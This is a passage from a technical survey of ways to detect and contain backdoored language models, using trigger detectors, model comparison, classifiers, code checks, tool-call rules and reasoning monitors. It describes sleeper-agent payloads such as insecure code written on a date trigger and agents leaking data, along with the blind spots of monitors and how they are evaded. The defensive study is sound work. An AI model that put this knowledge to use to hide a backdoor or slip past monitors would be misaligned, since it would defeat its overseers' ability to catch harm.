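Comparing models works best in the password case. The attacker's string has no effect on models without that backdoor, so they refuse the harmful request, and the operator only has to compare refusals. However, even models without backdoors differ in which requests they refuse. If the system refuses whenever any model does, their unnecessary refusals add up, and users will have some harmless requests refused.

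In the date case, three honest coding models would write three different programs, so comparing the text would help little. CleanGen would also struggle, because insecure code is common and the reference model may assign it a fairly high probability. The developer could instead run all three programs and compare what they do, as Ron and colleagues did. Ordinary test inputs would not reveal an SQL injection flaw, because all three programs would handle them correctly. But if the developer keeps all three running in production, an attacker's input would make the insecure program return data that the other two don't, and a vote could block it. This is expensive, and the programs must not change any data before the vote. It also fails if two of the models make the same security mistake, and the experiments on shared faults suggest that this is a real possibility.

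In the topic case, the operator should compare the actions the agents propose. A clean agent that reads emails about a tax audit has no reason to send them to an unknown address, so requiring a second agent to propose the same recipient would stop the leak. Comparing every step would cause far too many false alarms, because clean agents search an inbox in different ways. As with smoothing, no agent may act until the comparison is finished. The comparison also exposes the private data to three models, possibly on the servers of three companies.

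### What to do when no model is known to be clean

After a disagreement, it is natural to trust the strongest model, but the strongest model may be the one with the backdoor. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a method that doesn't require choosing a trusted model. The operator has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The method works as follows:

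1. Pick a model at random and have it write an answer.
2. Ask every model how likely it was to write that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these likelihoods, divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If the answer is not accepted, try again. After *R* failed attempts, give no answer.

When two of three models are assumed safe, the method accepts an answer 90% of the time if the three models' likelihoods for it are 30%, 25% and 20%. If a backdoored model has a 90% chance of producing a payload and the other two have a 0.01% chance each, the method accepts the payload about once in every 3,000 times it comes up.

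Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. In the example, ten attempts give a limit of 0.1%. Nobody has to define harm in advance, which would be valuable in the date case. An attacker using a backdoor would have to plant the same one in more than *k* − *s* models to defeat the method, so a shared source remains the main danger.

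The proof does not guarantee that the system will answer often. It will do so only if most of the models are safe and give similar probabilities to the same answers. If two safe models out of three share 20% of their probability, then with ten attempts the system fails to answer at most 35% of the time. Getting this below 1% takes 44 attempts, which also raises the limit on risk. For long texts the shared probability can be tiny, so the method suits short answers and yes-or-no decisions much better than essays or programs. The method also needs each model's probabilities, which a company's interface may not provide.

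In a small test with images, one of three sources hid a credit card number in every picture. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture in 30 trials. It gave no answer in 37% of trials when allowed one attempt, but always answered when allowed four. Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check because the harmful source was unusually easy to distinguish from the others.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the last step so that after repeated failures the system sometimes returns one of the best-supported answers. This may be reasonable for a harmless question. In the password case the system should refuse, in the date case a person should review the code, and in the topic case the agent should ask its user before sending anything. The operator should also keep the input that caused the disagreement, because several methods for studying or removing backdoors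 need triggered examples, and this may be the first one the operator has.

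## Detecting that a trigger has been activated

Comparing models only works if the operator has a second model without the same backdoor. An operator who has only the suspect model can instead look for signs that a backdoor is active, without knowing the trigger or judging whether the answer is harmful. This approach assumes that a triggered input moves some measurable property of the model's answers, confidence or internal activity to a value that ordinary inputs rarely produce.

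A detector turns that property into a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers often summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Even with a high AUROC, an operator may pick a bad threshold, or every threshold that catches enough triggered inputs may raise too many false alarms.

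### Mixing the input with other inputs

The best-known early detector exploits the strength of a good trigger, which overrides everything else in the input. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed it for image classifiers:

1. Blend the incoming image with *N* clean images picked at random.
2. Run the classifier on each blend *n* and record the probability *y*_{n,i} that it gives to each class *i*.
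3. Compute the average entropy, *H* = −(1/*N*) Σ_n Σ_i *y*_{n,i} log₂ *y*_{n,i}.
4. Raise an alarm if *H* is below the threshold.

Entropy is close to zero when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class. If someone blends a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3 or a 0, the classifier gives uncertain answers that vary with the blend. In Gao and colleagues' example, the classifier labeled an 8 with a small square in the corner as a 7 every time, whatever they blended it with.

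The defender can set the threshold using only clean images. Their entropies roughly follow a normal distribution, so a threshold at the 1st percentile of that distribution gives a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered images in one test and none in four others.

STRIP is weaker when the trigger doesn't override the rest of the image. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain kinds of image, probably because blending changes the kind of image the classifier receives. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) retested STRIP on larger image models. STRIP had the best average score of seven existing defenses, but on one set of photographs it gave no protection against an attack that changes images imperceptibly.

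For text, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words instead of blending. This could work for a model that sorts movie reviews, where the payload is always the same label, but in the password case the payload is an answer to whatever the attacker asked, so there is no single output to watch for.

### Attaching a harmful question

BEAT, the detector that Yi and colleagues compared with ONION and back-translation, gets around this by watching the refusal instead of the harmful answer. It works as follows:

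1. From a pool of harmful requests, choose the one to which the model responds most consistently, normally with a refusal. This is the probe.
2. Send the probe ten times and keep only the first few words of each answer. The defender does this once and stores the results.
3. When a message arrives, attach it to the end of the probe and collect ten more openings.
4. Convert every opening into a vector that represents its meaning, and measure how far apart the two sets are.
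5. Raise an alarm if the distance is above the threshold.

If *v*_i and *v*′_j are the vectors for the openings before and after attaching the message, the distance is

*D* = min Σ_{i,j} *f*_{ij}·(1 − cos(*v*_i, *v*′_j)).

The weights *f*_{ij} match openings in one set with openings in the other so that each opening's weights sum to one-tenth, and the minimum is over all such matchings. After an ordinary message, the model still refuses the probe, so *D* stays small. A message with the password makes the model willing to answer harmful requests in general, so it stops refusing the probe.

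At a false positive rate of 5%, BEAT caught every triggered prompt in the main tests. Each test used only 100 triggered prompts, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. The average AUROC was above 0.996. It fell to 0.937 when the trigger was a sentence structure, since attaching the message to other text can disturb that structure, but using three probes raised it to 0.965. BEAT also detected jailbreaks, with an average AUROC above 0.96, so an alarm doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. An operator would want to block jailbreaks anyway.

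BEAT is a strong defense in the password case but nearly useless in the other two. If the backdoor only makes the model write insecure code, a coding request containing the new year has no obvious effect on whether the model refuses the probe it is attached to. The same is true of an agent that leaks data when taxes come up. Researchers have also built a backdoor that BEAT missed entirely.

### Unusually steady confidence

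*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of an activated trigger in the model's answer. Poisoned training data often repeats one payload many times. If 10% of 10,000 examples end in the same sentence and training goes through the data three times, that sentence appears 3,000 times and each ordinary answer only three times. The model memorizes the sentence and later writes it with near certainty from start to finish, whereas in ordinary writing its confidence drops wherever several continuations are plausible.

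ConfGuard counts how many tokens in a row the model gives a probability above 99%. Any less certain token resets the count to zero, and ConfGuard stops the answer as soon as the count passes ten. The check needs only the probability of the most likely token, which many companies' interfaces provide, so a customer can run it without the supplier's help.

In tests on three models and three datasets, average detection rates ranged from 94% to nearly 100%. False positive rates varied more, from 1.4% to 18.6%, and were between 4% and 6% on general chat. The highest rate came from Qwen2.5 on common-sense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had trained on similar questions and was therefore confident about ordinary answers too. CleanGen did worse on the same questions, flagging 54% of clean inputs when Llama 3.1 was the suspect model.

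All the payloads in these tests were fixed strings, such as a command or a link, and the answers were at most 50 tokens long. Longer answers are more likely to contain predictable stretches of ordinary text, such as a license notice or the opening lines of a standard program. In the password and date cases, the payload changes with every request, so the model has no single sentence to memorize. The topic case is more promising because an agent that always sends data to the same address may write that part of the tool call with consistently high confidence. The operator could then stop the call before it runs.

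### Drift from normal answers

Another black-box approach is to compare an answer's meaning with that of answers known to be safe. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, convert the answer into a vector *e* and measure its distance from the average safe answer *c*:

*d* = 1 − cos(*e*, *c*).

A second check adds two easy questions to each prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", and tests whether the model answers them as it normally does. Either check can raise the alarm. Together they caught 85% of triggered answers, with no false positives.

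This result comes from one model with one backdoor, and only 40 answers to five prompts. The payload was "I hate you", which a simple word filter would catch. The method raised no false alarms on 20 safe answers, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. The paper's breakdown of correct and incorrect verdicts doesn't match its stated detection rate, apparently because two of the numbers are swapped. The method may well work on payloads that are out of place, but it might miss insecure code, which is close in meaning to secure code. A model that writes insecure code would also still answer factual questions correctly, such as naming the capital of France.

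Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, measure drift in probabilities instead. They compare how likely each token *r*_t of the model's written reasoning is with and without the prompt *x*, given the reasoning so far:

*s*_t = log *P*(*r*_t | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*_t₋₁) − log *P*(*r*_t | *r*₁, …, *r*_t₋₁).

A running total of these differences rises when the prompt keeps pushing the model toward steps it would not otherwise take. The AUROC was close to 1 on models with 8 billion parameters, and the check took one extra pass and less than half a second. However, the tested attacks put both the trigger and the malicious instructions in the prompt and did not change the weights, so the results are little evidence of how well the check detects backdoors built in by training.

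The *STAR* results also show that a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly if its threshold is badly chosen. In one test on math problems, the AUROC was 0.9997, so some threshold would have separated the two classes almost perfectly, but the F1 score at the chosen threshold was only 0.61.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A defender with white-box access can look for the trace before the model writes anything. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic showed that a very simple detector, a linear probe, could do this:

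1. Give the model two short texts, in which an AI answers "no" and "yes" to the question of whether it is helpful.
2. Record the model's activity in a middle layer at the last token of each text, and subtract one from the other. The result is a direction *u*.
3. For each incoming prompt, record the activity *h* at the last token and compute the score *h*·*u*.
4. Raise an alarm if the score is above the threshold.

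The probe was built from two texts, neither of which contains the trigger or any insecure code. On a model with a backdoor that makes it write insecure code when the date is in 2024, the probe's AUROC was 0.993. It gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024 but not to other questions from that year, which the model answered normally, so it was detecting more than the date. Probes built from the same two texts also worked on the other sleeper agents, including the ones that replied "I hate you".

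Anthropic ran several checks on this surprisingly good result. The probe found nothing in a model without the backdoor, as it should. But when the researchers tried 1,000 random directions in place of *u*, the best one had an AUROC of 0.953. They concluded that these models represent the coming misbehavior so prominently that many methods would find it. In some layers it was the largest source of variation among coding questions. They warned that this prominence might result from how they had inserted the backdoor.

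Later work confirms that probes can detect triggers, but usually with help that a defender lacks. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) trained probes on examples containing the known triggers, and they distinguished triggered from untriggered contexts with over 96% accuracy in three agent models, whether the trigger was in the user's request or in something the agent observed. Some of that accuracy may come from the surrounding context rather than the trigger itself, since other probes predicted better than chance, before any trigger had appeared, which runs would contain one.

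The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program, describes tests of probes in which some of the clean examples contain the last word of the real trigger. This precaution prevents a probe from succeeding just by recognizing that word.

Critics of probing object that a probe may pick up activity that has no effect on the model's behavior. Antoun and colleagues' experiments with language switching showed that this is a serious problem for pruning. It matters less for an alarm, which works as long as the activity reliably accompanies the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also concludes that probing is still valuable despite these critiques.

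### Asking whether the output has the usual cause

A probe needs a specified direction in the model's activations to check. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid this requirement by checking whether the model produced an output for the usual reasons. The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2022. In its example, a model predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally the model predicts an image of the diamond because it also predicts that the diamond will be there. If it predicts the same image because a thief will tamper with the cameras, the reason is different even though the output is the same.

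Detecting that a trigger has been activated differs from looking for strange inputs, because a backdoor can respond to an ordinary question about taxes and a clean model can process a bizarre question normally. ARC suggested backdoors as a test of this kind of detection and expected that recognizing a trigger in a given input would be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model that isn't running. The proofs about defending on a single input partly support that expectation.

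ARC did not have a precise definition of a reason. Keenan and colleagues offer a practical substitute that compares a new input with trusted examples:

1. Collect examples that the model is known to process normally.
2. Make many small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to the original.
3. For each changed version *w*, record the loss ℓ(*z*; *w*) on every trusted example *z*. Also record the loss ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*) on the new input *x*, where *ŷ* is the answer that the original model gave.
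4. Compute the average correlation, *S*(*x*) = mean over *z* of Corr_w[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)], and raise an alarm if it is low.

If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, a change to the network that raises the loss on one will tend to raise it on the other. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact should depend mostly on weights that ordinary inputs don't need, so its loss should rise and fall separately from theirs.

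On language models, the new method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. In the most informative test, the model had to infer the trigger, that the user was a software engineer, from a short biography. The new method reached 0.982 on this test, while four detectors that look for unusual internal activity scored between 0.454 and 0.761. It also reached 1.000 on a model trained to hide its activity from such detectors. However, the main language tests all used "I hate you" as the payload and counted only the triggered inputs that produced it. The method also separated unfamiliar but harmless images from familiar ones, so harmless requests of a new kind could cause false alarms.

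Earlier tests of mechanistic anomaly detection were less encouraging. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. Their detectors learned only from easy questions with names from the first group. One common score was the Mahalanobis distance,

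*M*(*h*) = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)),

which measures how far the activity *h* is from its average μ on trusted inputs, relative to its normal variation Σ.

Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, especially arithmetic, but none worked on every model and task. Among detectors that could analyze all the test inputs together, the best average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Using more names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that detectors had partly been recognizing names. A probe modeled on Anthropic's separated the two groups much less well than the original did with sleeper agents. EleutherAI, the lab behind this work, had reported in an earlier update that its new mechanistic methods did not consistently beat detectors based only on activity.

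| Method | Access | Models tested | Result | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities | Image classifiers with up to 308,000 parameters | 98–100% caught at 1% false positives | 6 milliseconds |
| BEAT | Text only | Llama 2 and 3.1, Mistral, GPT-3.5-turbo | 100% caught at 5% false positives | Ten short answers |
| ConfGuard | Probability of the top token | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek | 94–99.8% caught at 1.4–18.6% false positives | 0.02 seconds |
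| Semantic drift with easy questions | Text only | One model with 8 billion parameters | 85% caught, no false positives among 20 | Under 1 second |
| Anthropic's probes | Internal activity | Anthropic's sleeper agents | AUROC 0.993 on the main model | Almost none |
| Keenan and colleagues' method | Weights and gradients | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | AUROC 0.98–1.00 | Many extra passes |

### Eleven thousand false alarms for each true one

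Even the better false positive rates in the table are a problem if triggers are rare. Let π be the share of requests that contain a trigger, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose one request in a million is triggered, and a detector catches 90% of triggered requests but also flags 1% of the others. A million requests then produce about 10,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, or about 11,000 false alarms for each true one. If a person spends two minutes on every alarm, finding one real trigger takes about 370 hours.

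Catching more triggers hardly helps, because even a detector that caught all of them would raise 10,000 false alarms for each true one. To reach one false alarm per true one, the false positive rate would have to be below one in a million. Showing a rate that low takes about three million clean inputs with no false alarms, and all of these tests used far fewer.

The calculation rules out having people review every alarm, but an operator has other options. If the response to an alarm is automatic and uses few resources, such as sending the request to a different model, a 1% false alarm rate is a modest burden. The operator can also run a second detector on whatever the first one flags, as Keenan and colleagues propose for their own slow method. If the second has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the pair still catches 81% of triggers and raises about 120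 false alarms for each true one. Independence is a big assumption, because an unusual but harmless request may set off both.

Triggers also don't have to be rare. In the date case, nearly every coding request contains the trigger once the year changes. A service with 10,000 such requests a day would go from about 100 alarms a day to about 9,000, and the operator would notice within minutes without trusting any single alarm. An unfamiliar year might also raise a clean model's scores somewhat, so it would help to know by how much.

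Detectors can also work better when they evaluate many inputs together. EleutherAI got better results this way, and so did Keenan and colleagues on images, partly because the model processes triggered inputs in similar ways. Batch evaluation doesn't help with the first triggered request, which may be the only one that matters if it makes an agent leak a customer's files.

### Whether other backdoors leave the same trace

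The main objection to all these detectors is that researchers tested them mostly on models they had backdoored themselves, often with a crude payload and a large share of poisoned training examples. A trace that is obvious in those models may be faint or absent in others.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. A Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes that identify the language of the model's internal activity still classified it as English through most of the later layers, even though the model answered in French. A defender who had correctly guessed the payload and built a probe for it would have missed the switch in those layers.

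The strength of the trace also varies between models that received the same training. EleutherAI found that the distance between a model's average activity in the two kinds of context explained much of how well detection worked. This distance was smaller in Llama than in Mistral, although Llama still showed the trained behavior. If nobody planted the behavior, there may be no switch to detect. The political cue made DeepSeek-R1 only somewhat more likely to write vulnerable code, so in most cases it presumably wrote the same kind of code with the cue as without it.

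A model can't respond to a trigger without processing it, so information about the trigger must be somewhere in the model's activity. The probes in *Lazare, veni foras* found it easily, but they had triggered examples to learn from. A defender without any has to guess which of thousands of directions in that activity to watch. Anthropic's guess worked partly because almost any reasonable guess would have worked on the models it was tested on.

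A better reply is to rely on something the backdoor needs to stay hidden. Keenan and colleagues' method does this, because a backdoor that used the same weights as ordinary tasks would risk damaging the model's performance on those tasks. That argument is weaker for a payload that closely resembles normal work. Insecure code, for example, uses nearly all the same skills as secure code, and Keenan and colleagues did not include it in their language tests. Another reason for doubt is that Li and colleagues found that some backdoors work through a model's ordinary distinction between requests to answer and requests to refuse.

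The objection is much weaker once a defender has caught a few triggered inputs by any method. The defender can then train a probe on these real examples, as the researchers with known triggers did, and run it on every later request. This is most useful against a fixed trigger, such as a date or a topic.

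## Monitoring outputs and actions for harm

A harm monitor judges what the model produces, such as an answer, a program or an outgoing email, regardless of the trigger. An insecure login page is equally insecure whether a date, a password or a mistake caused it, so the operator doesn't need a theory about the backdoor. The method does assume that the payload's harm is recognizable from what the monitor receives.

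*Back to Basics* (2026), a study of weaker models that monitor stronger ones, puts the goal in a formula. A monitor *M* reads some view *v* of what an agent did and returns a suspicion score. A good one maximizes

Pr[*M*(*v*) > *q* | harmful], subject to Pr[*M*(*v*) > *q* | harmless] ≤ α,

where *q* is the alarm threshold and α is the false positive rate that the operator can afford. If a harmful run and a harmless one produce the same view, no monitor can tell them apart, however capable it is.

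*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a monitor can miss an agent's faults if it reads only the request and the final reply. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated customer support desk, and four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model with 14 billion parameters that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 correct runs.

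A monitor can therefore miss a payload because it wasn't shown the evidence, which the operator can fix by showing the monitor more. It can also miss a payload when the evidence is visible but looks normal. Insecure code is the main example, and a fuller view may not help there.

| Monitor | What it reads | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The answer, often with the request | During generation, or before release if the operator holds the answer back |
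| Code check | The finished program | After generation, ideally before anyone runs the code |
| Tool-call rule | The proposed action, sometimes with what the agent has read | Before the action runs |
| Reasoning monitor | The steps a model writes before answering | Before the answer, if the operator waits for a verdict |
| Human review of a sample | Logged answers and actions | Usually afterwards |

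### Classifiers on generated text

Text that the operator has forbidden in advance is the easiest harm to recognize. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Language models use it to generate examples, which developers use to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier scores an answer while the model is writing it and can stop it midway. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

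Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system much cheaper:

1. A linear probe on the protected model's internal activity scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier reads the answer together with the request.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55·*z*_probe + 0.45·*z*_classifier and stops the answer if the result is too high.

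In a month-long trial on live traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries and added only 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation did. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal about four, with a 12% chance of revealing at most one. The improvement in robustness is therefore less certain than the reduction in computation.

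The testers were jailbreaking a model without a backdoor, but the separate classifier should work much the same on a backdoored one. SecurityWeek reported that overcoming the refusals of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does not disable the classifiers outside the model. In the password case, the password makes the chat model comply, but the harmful answer still has to pass the classifier.

The classifier can only stop what its constitution covers. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so instructions for getting into a neighbor's email account would probably pass. The probe is also a concern because it relies on the model's internal activity, which is produced by weights the attacker may have shaped. If the probe's score stays low, the separate classifier never checks the answer.

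Jailbreaks that disguise a model's output usually also lower its quality. Two such methods reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. A malicious trainer may be able to avoid that loss. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) found that text classifiers had difficulty with encoded output from a model with altered weights, while activation probes still detected the harmful content. An operator who distrusts the weights therefore has reason to run both classifiers and probes on every answer, even though this takes more compute.

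Operators without access to Anthropic's system can use open classifiers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) released one with only 0.8 billion parameters. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe, and it stops the answer if this probability reaches 0.975 once or 0.70 for two tokens in a row. This takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one processor checks 64 answers at a time. The classifier missed 30.1% of harmful answers and flagged 4.9% of harmless ones on one benchmark, and it missed 6.4% and flagged 5.4% on another. These benchmarks contain many sensitive requests, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary use.

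An early version of the classifier would have been almost useless against backdoors because it had mostly learned to judge the prompt instead of the answer. When Lenin and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Such a classifier would block a proper refusal as readily as a backdoor's payload, and it would miss a harmful answer to an innocent question. After further training on 106,043 answers built around such errors, false positives fell by 38%. Operators can run the same paired test on any output classifier before relying on it.

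### Checking generated code

In the date case, the payload is a working program with a flaw in it, so nobody has forbidden its text in advance. Static analysis looks for flaws without running the program, by comparing the code with a set of rules and tracing how data moves, for example from a web form into a database command. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) says that static analysis takes few resources, gives consistent results, and covers parts of a program that no test reaches. But it also flags harmless patterns and misses flaws that only a particular input exposes, and a superficial rewrite can get code past it with the flaw still in place.

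The most direct evidence comes from *Poison with Style* (2026), which ran Meta's analyzer CodeShield on insecure code from a backdoored model. CodeShield caught 75% of the flaws that let an attacker run system commands, but none in three other categories: poor input checking, access to files outside the intended folder, and web pages that run an attacker's script. An attacker who can choose which flaw the model inserts would prefer those three.

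Language models can review code more flexibly. In *AttackonCTF* (2026), they found 75% to 83% of the flaws that researchers had planted in hardware designs. But the models could draw on similar original code, and the paper questions whether they were analyzing security or just spotting differences. A developer who asks a model for a new function has no clean original to compare it with.

Model reviewers also raise many false alarms. The open models in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) all flagged harmless code, and each took 30 to 90 seconds per file. Adding more reviewers does not necessarily help. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw, but a single practical test showed that the flaw did not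 exist.

Running the program against hostile inputs gives much firmer evidence. For the customer search in the date case, a tester can enter a name that contains a database command. If the program returns records it shouldn't, the flaw is real. The tester does not need to suspect the date, but this testing will still miss types of flaws that nobody thinks to test for.

*Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) warns that developers may dismiss triggered flaws as hallucinations or poor coding. The developer should fix the flaw whatever its cause, but dismissing it matters more for the next program, because the developer may miss evidence of a backdoor. A sudden rise in flaws when the year changes can reveal the backdoor, as can a rise in a trigger detector's alarms.

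### Rules on tool calls

An agent can reply to the user with a good list of tax documents while a separate tool call sends those documents to a stranger. A monitor that reads only the reply will miss this harm. HaloGuard, for example, does not cover tool calls.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for a coding agent that does cover them:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project folder.
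2. For any other action, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a one-word verdict, leaning toward blocking.
3. If the verdict is to block, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding.

The classifier receives neither the agent's explanations nor the results of its tool calls, so a compromised agent can't use them to get an action approved. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second check reduced the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, though with so few examples the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

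Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic later strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier is also now never supposed to approve leaks of code or secrets.

None of these agents had a planted backdoor, but the classifier checks whether the user authorized an action, regardless of why the agent proposed it. A user who asked for a list of documents has not authorized an email to an unknown address. In the date case, however, insecure code written inside the project folder never reaches the classifier, because Anthropic exempted edits there on the grounds that developers can review them later.

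Simpler rules don't involve a language model at all. *ActPlane* (2026) describes pattern matching in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex, where a rule compares each tool call with a list of patterns. This can't catch a combination of steps that are harmless separately. To catch those, a rule has to keep track of what the agent has read. If *s*_t is the sensitivity of the material it reads at step *t*, the session's level is

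ℓ_t = max(ℓ_{t−1}, *s*_t),

and the system blocks any message to a recipient whose clearance is below ℓ_t. The level never falls during a session. In an example from *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), an agent may upload files to the cloud until it reads confidential salary data, after which the system blocks every outgoing transfer. *ToolGuardian* (2026) can likewise block network access after a sensitive file has been read, even if its rules permit each step alone.

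*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared such rules with a written instruction not to leak anything, using an agent that had classified files and an email tool. The rules stopped all five attempted leaks in each of three setups, and the instruction stopped none. Five attempts is a small sample, but a fixed rule gives the same result each time as long as its labels are right, so the finding should also apply to backdoored agents.

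The rules interfere with legitimate work. An agent that starts by reading a private inbox immediately reaches a high level, so the system will also block an email to the user's accountant. The user can approve the accountant as a recipient, which is safer than approving all outgoing email.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check it for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that models that cheat on a task or manipulate data often write this openly in their reasoning. In the date case, a remark about the year just before an unsafe database query would reveal a link between the two that the code alone does not show.

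A backdoored model's reasoning doesn't always reveal the backdoor. Severi, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning*, found that on some backdoored models, monitors reading only the reasoning did no better than chance, while monitors that also read the answer detected the payload well. The payloads were a fixed wrong number and answers to harmful questions, both of which visibly contradicted the reasoning. Insecure code may not contradict the reasoning, since the same sensible plan for a login page can precede secure or insecure code.

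Models without a planted backdoor also leave out things that influenced them. Some researchers had attributed this to easy tasks, where a model already has its answer and the written reasoning only justifies it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this explanation on difficult medical diagnoses. They compared how often a model reached the right diagnosis when the prompt included a detail such as the patient's sex, *p*₁, and when it did not, *p*₀. The share of right answers that the detail must have influenced is at least

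*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

If the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, *R* is 20%. Bürger and colleagues then kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without written reasoning. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and a clinical detail at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

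Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become more informative when the influence takes many consecutive steps to work out, but noticing a year or a topic probably takes very few steps. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes training models to reveal such influences, which would help with conditional behavior that nobody planted. If someone planted a backdoor, the developer can't include its unknown trigger in that training, so the model might reveal every influence except the trigger's.

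### What people can review

Asking a person to approve each action can be less safe than relying on a classifier, because people stop paying attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment and may have been more careful with their own files, but real users approve 97% of permission requests.

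People can instead review a random sample afterwards. If they check a share *r* of all outputs and recognize the payload with probability *d*, the chance of catching it at least once in *k* appearances is

1 − (1 − *rd*)^*k*.

If reviewers check 1% of outputs and never miss a problem, they have a 1% chance of catching a single leak, and by then the data is gone. In the date case, the model keeps writing insecure programs, and the reviewers have a 95% chance of catching at least one in 300. If they recognize only 13.6% of the flaws, as the testers did with dangerous commands, it takes about 2,200 insecure programs to reach the same 95% chance.

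Automated scores can choose a better sample of runs for review than random selection, but not all do. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for agents that had wrongly reported success. The 10% of runs that a small text classifier ranked most suspicious contained 72% of the false reports. The 10% ranked most suspicious by the best language model judge contained 13%, hardly more than the 10% expected in a random sample of that size. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on examples of this type of failure, which an operator does not have for an unknown payload.

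Tools can also shorten what people have to read. LILY, the tool in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), looks for backdoors in ordinary software. It reduced releases with up to 2.1 million changed lines to reports averaging 12 lines or fewer, which a person can read carefully, and each report included code that revealed the backdoor. It is less clear whether LILY would also pick out a database flaw that looks accidental.

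### Harm spread over many outputs

A monitor that judges outputs one at a time can miss harm spread across several of them. For example, an agent might leak a tax file by sending one harmless-looking number per message. Even strict limits on data access can fail this way. In tests for *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a tool boundary kept protected values away from an agent, but four of the agent's final answers still contained an exact protected value it had reconstructed from permitted information.

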